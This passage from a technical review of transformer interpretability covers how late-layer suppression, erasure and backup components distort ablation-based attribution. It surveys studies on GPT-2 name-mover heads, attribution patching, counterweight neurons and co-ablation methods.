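Most of this opposition occurs in the first two-thirds of the network. Lad and colleagues find that prediction neurons only start to appear around the middle, so much of the opposition occurs before there is a next-token prediction to calibrate. GPT-2 lacks this opposition but still shows the final-layer suppression that Lv and colleagues found, so late suppression doesn't depend on the opposition.

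*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examines looped models, which run the same block of layers several times. In most of these models, prediction and suppression neurons sit mainly in a final block that runs only once. This is weak evidence against the idea that suppression is mostly repeated correction, which would fit more naturally in the repeated block.

Another possibility, proposed by McGrath and colleagues, is that late layers clear away information the model has finished using. On the capital-city prompts, for example, attention heads in GPT-2 small bring the country's name to the last position, an MLP uses it to produce the capital, and later components suppress the country's name. The country's name is an intermediate result, though, and it is less obvious why a model would clear the answer itself just before it is needed.

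Oskin interprets the large background of opposing contributions as upkeep of this general sort. About three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the stream it receives, regardless of which token the model is about to predict. Oskin also looked for circuits dedicated to suppressing a rival token. Removing eight components that promoted the winner changed the prediction in 30 to 72 percent of cases. Removing eight that suppressed the loser made the loser win in only 8 to 26 percent of cases, no more often than for any other token.

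These results are evidence against dedicated suppressors of particular rivals. They are weaker evidence about suppression of the top prediction, and they don't rule out anti-erasure, because the rule "remove 70 percent of whatever is there" is itself a fixed linear function. A layer that applied this rule for upkeep would remove less after an ablation, exactly as a calibrating layer would, so anti-erasure alone can't show whether a layer is doing upkeep or calibration.

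Copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023, is much narrower. Some attention heads push down a token when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. Rushing and Nanda note that ablating the heads that promote the token also weakens this suppression, so it is a clear case of anti-erasure. The two suppressing heads that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 small fit this pattern, since they mainly push down the country, which is in the prompt, and leave the capital largely alone. But copy suppression can't explain the Chinchilla result, because the suppression there came from MLP layers and the prompts generally didn't contain the answer.

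Finally, McGrath and colleagues conjectured that the Hydra effect may arise because gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, making it useful for others to compensate. This "natural dropout" would explain a backup better than an eraser, which reduces a useful contribution even when no component is broken.

The pattern across models doesn't much support the conjecture either. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, and the Phi design that Patrawala and colleagues examined also includes dropout. If opposition between layers were a defence against failing parts, these models should show more opposition, but they are the two families that show none. This is only indirect evidence about the late-layer effect.

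### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations differ most in what they predict would happen in an otherwise intact model if a researcher could identify the neurons that suppress the top token in each context and hold them at their average activation.

| Explanation | Where suppression should be strongest | Expected result of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Where earlier layers are overconfident | Same top token, worse calibration, large losses on wrong guesses |
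| Iterative inference | Where the current guess is most wrong | Some top tokens change and accuracy falls |
| Clearing used information | Where later layers no longer need a feature | Intermediate results, such as the country, become more likely |
| Copy suppression | On tokens already in the text | More unwanted repetition |
| Robustness to failure | No particular pattern | Little harm until another component fails |

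No one seems to have run this test on the anti-erasure neurons, and worse calibration would not show what they are for. If we remove neurons from a well-calibrated model because they lower the top token's logit, the model's confidence will rise and its calibration will usually get worse, whatever their purpose. An unchanged top token would also be weak evidence, since raising the logit of the token already in first place can't change which token is first.

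A sharper test would compare two groups of prompts on which the top token has the same lead before the late layers but a different chance of being right. If the suppression serves calibration and the layers can detect this difference, they should remove more of the lead in the group where the model is less reliable. A layer doing fixed linear upkeep should remove about the same share in both groups. Equal shares wouldn't rule out calibration, because a calibrating layer could apply one fixed discount to every lead. The researcher would then need to check whether that discount matches the model's average overconfidence.

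## What erasure does to attribution by ablation

Researchers mostly ablate components to find out which ones a behaviour depends on, and erasure makes the answer depend on how they measure it. In the running example, the head's direct effect on the token's logit is 2.0, ignoring the 1.4 that the MLP layer subtracts in response. Ablating the head removes both, so the logit falls by only 0.6. Both numbers are correct, but neither reliably measures how much the head matters compared with other components.

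Suppose a second head adds 1.0 to the same logit and no later component responds to it. The first head matters twice as much as the second when measured by direct effect, but less when measured by ablation (0.6 versus 1.0). Rushing and Nanda see no obvious way to settle this. If later layers fully make up for a component's large direct effect, the component could be irrelevant, or it could be important but compensated for.

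### Misranked heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case is indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and researchers score it by the gap between the two names' logits. In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. These include "name movers", which copy the right name to the output, and "backup name movers", which copy it more strongly when the name movers are ablated.

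Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each of the model's 144 heads in two directions across 1,000 pairs of prompts. In the first, a resample ablation, they ran the normal prompt and replaced a head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt where no name repeats. In the second, they ran the corrupted prompt and inserted the head's output from the normal prompt. The two results differ by an interaction effect, which measures how much the head's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model.

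Inserting one name mover, L9H9, widened the gap by 2.575, more than inserting any other head did. Removing it narrowed the gap by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The interaction effect was therefore −2.281, nearly as large in magnitude as the head's whole contribution.

Comparing the two directions of patching can miss a layer that erases a fixed proportion of what a head writes. If a layer always cancelled 70 percent of what the head wrote, inserting and removing the head would each give 0.6, and the interaction would be zero. This kind of erasure only shows up when we compare total effects with direct effects. L9H9 probably loses so much because other heads can supply the right name on the normal prompt but not on the corrupted one.

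Ranking heads by insertion can also fail. Nine heads in the circuit help detect the repeated name, so they have nothing to detect on a corrupted prompt without one. Ranking by ablation puts all nine in the top 26, while ranking by insertion puts only one there.

Scores for single heads also don't add up to the score for a group. Ablating the 26 circuit heads together narrows the gap by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads narrows it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads widen the gap by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and narrow it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. A common test of a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it, which would measure only the first of these effects.

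### Direct effects can mislead too

Janiak and colleagues argued against relying on direct effects, using as their example gelu-4l, the four-layer model in which attention heads in the third layer cancel most of the output of one early head. The problem is the same when MLP layers do the erasing.

They measured the early head's direct effect on the gap between the model's top two predictions, at every position in 30 training texts, and compared it with the effect of the erasure. The correlation was −0.70. On average, the erasing heads removed about 61 percent of the early head's apparent contribution.

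They then looked for tokens that the early head's output happens to favour and wrote prompts that lead to those tokens. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the head's direct effect suggests that it helped the model choose "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, its direct effect hardly changed. Four other heads also had large direct effects on these prompts, but those effects changed a lot under the same test.

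This shows that the head wasn't using the prompt, but not that later heads erased its output. A head that always writes the same vector would pass the test even if nothing erased that vector. The 61 percent figure is the evidence for erasure.

### False negatives in automated search

Searching for important components by ablation is slow because each component needs its own run. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied a faster method called attribution patching. It estimates every component's total effect from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation.

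The estimate can fail when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its indirect effect, which is its effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, so the total is 0.2. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is 10 percent too large in magnitude, it is −1.98 and the estimated total is 0.02. That is a tenth of the true total, so an automated search could easily discard the component.

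Kramár and colleagues found this kind of error among MLP neurons in Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in. They highlighted three neurons that the method had badly underrated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, while the median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

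GradDrop corrects for this cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. When the blocked layer is the one that cancels the component's direct effect, the estimate includes that effect in full. Averaging over many prompts also helps, because the near-cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts.

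GradDrop mainly corrects the estimate of the total effect. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the total effect underweights components that later layers compensate for, and they expect GradDrop to help with this only somewhat. It helps only slightly in the running example. If the model has 32 layers and one of them does all the erasing, GradDrop scores the head at about 0.65 instead of 0.6, because only one of the estimates leaves out the erasing layer.

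### Why large components usually survive

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair does limited damage to circuit search, because the search only requires judging whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter far more than the rest. If one head contributes 2.0 and most contribute less than 0.05, the first head still scores 0.6 after losing 70 percent of its score.

The GPT-2 results fit this argument well. L9H9 lost almost nine tenths of its score but still ranked 12th, well within a 26-head circuit. However, four of the backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by insertion but between 15th and 128th by ablation.

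Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their argument is limited because repair varies between components, so a search can wrongly include or exclude borderline ones. Their argument also depends on repair being partial, and they warn that it can be complete or even excessive on narrow sets of prompts. Circuit studies usually use such sets.

### Naming a neuron

Erasure also makes it easy to mislabel an MLP neuron. Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the texts on which it fires most. If earlier heads promote "baseball" and a neuron responds by suppressing it, the neuron fires most where "baseball" is likely to come next. The neuron then appears to help predict the word, although it lowers the word's logit.

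The other common method, also used to find suppression neurons, is to infer from a neuron's output weights which tokens it raises or lowers. This avoids the baseball mistake if the researcher gets the sign right, but it doesn't show the neuron's role in a computation. The last-layer neuron that Ahmad and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct opposes the correct answer by around 2.9 logits on both true and false statements, even though its weights link it to the word "false" and suggest that it would push the model towards answering "false".

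If a researcher ablates the neurons that drive this neuron, it stops opposing the answer and its contribution rises. The researcher may then call it a "backup" neuron, which is a third wrong name for it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the literature on self-repair has made this mistake.

### Ablation as a dose

Their argument starts from the scale introduced earlier, where writing a value $v$ into a unit applies a dose of $\lambda = 2(m-v)/\Delta$. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint $m$ is then 3, and $\Delta$, the partner's value minus the clean value, is 2 − 4 = −2.

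| Value written | Dose | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | None, since this is the clean value |
| 3 | 0 | Removes the difference between true and false |
| 2 | −1 | Swaps in the partner's value |
| 0 | −3 | Goes well beyond the swap |

Zero ablation therefore does far more than remove the signal. On the false statement, where the clean value is 2 and the partner's is 4, setting the value to zero gives a dose of +3, which exaggerates the original signal instead of reversing it. The doses for the two statements average to 0, even though neither is close to 0.

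To see how later units respond, Ahmad and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models simple factual statements to judge true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the dose on these core neurons and measured how much each later unit supported or opposed the correct verdict. They did this by swapping the unit's activation for its value on the partner statement under the matching dose.

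A straight line, $E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$, was fitted for each unit. Of 81 units that the core could reach, 68 had slopes $\gamma$ clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, the counterweights, so their contributions rose as the core's signal fell. The other 16 had positive slopes, meaning they passed the core's signal on.

They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. Held-out $R^2$ ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across the four models, where 1 is perfect prediction. This matters because a backup that switches on only when the signal fails should stay flat at first and then rise, while a counterweight should respond from the start. The Qwen neuron behaves like a counterweight, as its opposition weakens steadily from the start, and at stronger doses it supports the verdict.

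Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation eases opposition that was already present and does not trigger a repair. They found the same pattern on the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes. Wang and colleagues had called several of these heads backups. A copy-suppression head, which pushes down tokens already in the text, had by far the steepest slope.

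The straight-line fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, and interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at those doses better than the line did. The response also levels off beyond −1. Finally, the lines describe averages over hundreds of statements, and a unit's average could rise smoothly even if the unit switched on at a different dose for each statement.

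"Counterweight" is also a broader term than "suppressor". It requires only a negative slope, so it includes units that already support the verdict in the intact model and support it more after the ablation. One such neuron in Mistral-7B contributes about +0.2 in the intact model, according to its fitted line. Its increase could be described as the release of an opposition, but the data fit a partly active backup just as well.

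Their finding that normalisation explains at most 4.5 percent of the response comes from only one neuron in each of three models. They say that studies using deletion still need to control for normalisation.

The experiments cover one true-or-false task, with a smaller test on names in GPT-2. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test late MLP layers as a whole. They selected the 81 units for having output weights linked to words about truth or falsity, so the units aren't a representative sample. A backup that is inactive in the intact model and activates only after an ablation would contradict their account, and they acknowledge that their results don't rule one out elsewhere.

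### Looking for dormant backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) develop a method to find these components. They prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. The backup in the toy model, for example, writes zero in the intact run and ablating it changes nothing, so it looks like an irrelevant component until the component it backs up is removed.

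Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with a chosen set of primary components present and once with that set removed. It ranks candidates by how much the size of their effect grows when the set is removed. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and looked for the eight documented backups among the remaining 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 percent of the time. For GradDrop, the best score from the intact model, the figure was 66.5 percent.

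The result depends on which heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, slightly worse than chance. The backups also compensate for the loss of the name movers. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the gap between the two names fell by a further 0.57.

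This is good evidence that intact-model measurements miss components that matter after an ablation, but it isn't a clear case of dormancy. The eight backups together already contribute +0.57 to the gap in the intact model, and +1.68 when the name movers are removed. Their contribution also grows as more name movers are removed, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect of counterweights. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the backups have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present.

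The method also misses erasers unless the researcher checks the negative end of the ranking. In the running example, ablating the MLP layer raises the logit by 1.4 while the head is present and has no effect once the head is removed. Because the layer's effect has shrunk, the layer gets a negative score. Gong and colleagues tested attention heads, not MLPs, so their results aren't evidence for or against the claim that late MLP layers erase.

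### What a careful study does

The easiest precaution is to report direct and total effects together. If a component has a direct effect of 2.0 but ablating it causes a drop of only 0.6, something downstream responded to the ablation, though these two numbers don't identify what.

Breaking down the downstream changes by layer helps distinguish erasers from backups, because an eraser's direct effect rises towards zero while a backup's rises above zero. But this method attributes each change to the layer that writes it to the logits, even when an earlier layer caused it.

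Some of the apparent repair can come from normalisation, so Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation scale fixed during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this in their search for backups, their figure rose from 94.1 to 98.3 percent. But fixing the scale also removes any real influence that works through it, including that of entropy neurons.

Rushing and Nanda also advise against zero ablation, which disturbs the scale most. Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its normal states, but the researcher still doesn't choose the size of the change.

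Patching a single path is more precise. In the running example, the researcher can remove the head's output from the MLP layer's input while leaving it in the residual stream. The head still adds 2.0, the MLP layer stops subtracting 1.4, and the logit rises from 8.6 to 10.0. This isolates the erasure, but a model has far more paths than components, so the researcher needs to suspect a particular pair of components first.

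Ablating two components together shows whether they are linked. The table extends the running example to a later backup component, which contributes nothing in the intact model but adds 1.4 when the head is missing.

| Change in logit | Later component erases | Later component is a backup | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the head | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Ablate the later component | +1.4 | 0 | +1.4 |
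| Ablate both | −0.6 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Joint change minus the sum of the separate changes | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |

The last row shows that the two components are linked, but it is the same whether the later one is an eraser or a backup. Ablating the later component alone distinguishes the two cases, because this raises the logit if the component is an eraser and changes nothing if it is a backup. The compute needed for joint ablation also grows quickly. Even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger groups can interact in ways that no pair does.

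Finally, the researcher can vary the strength of the intervention. If halving the head's output also halves the MLP layer's subtraction, the layer is responding in proportion. If the subtraction barely changes until the head's output is nearly gone, the response looks more like a switch. Averaging across prompts can make many switch-like responses look proportional, so it helps to inspect prompts individually. It also helps to keep activations within the range the model normally produces. Ahmad and colleagues could set that range using matched true and false statements, but most predictions in ordinary text have no such natural counterpart.
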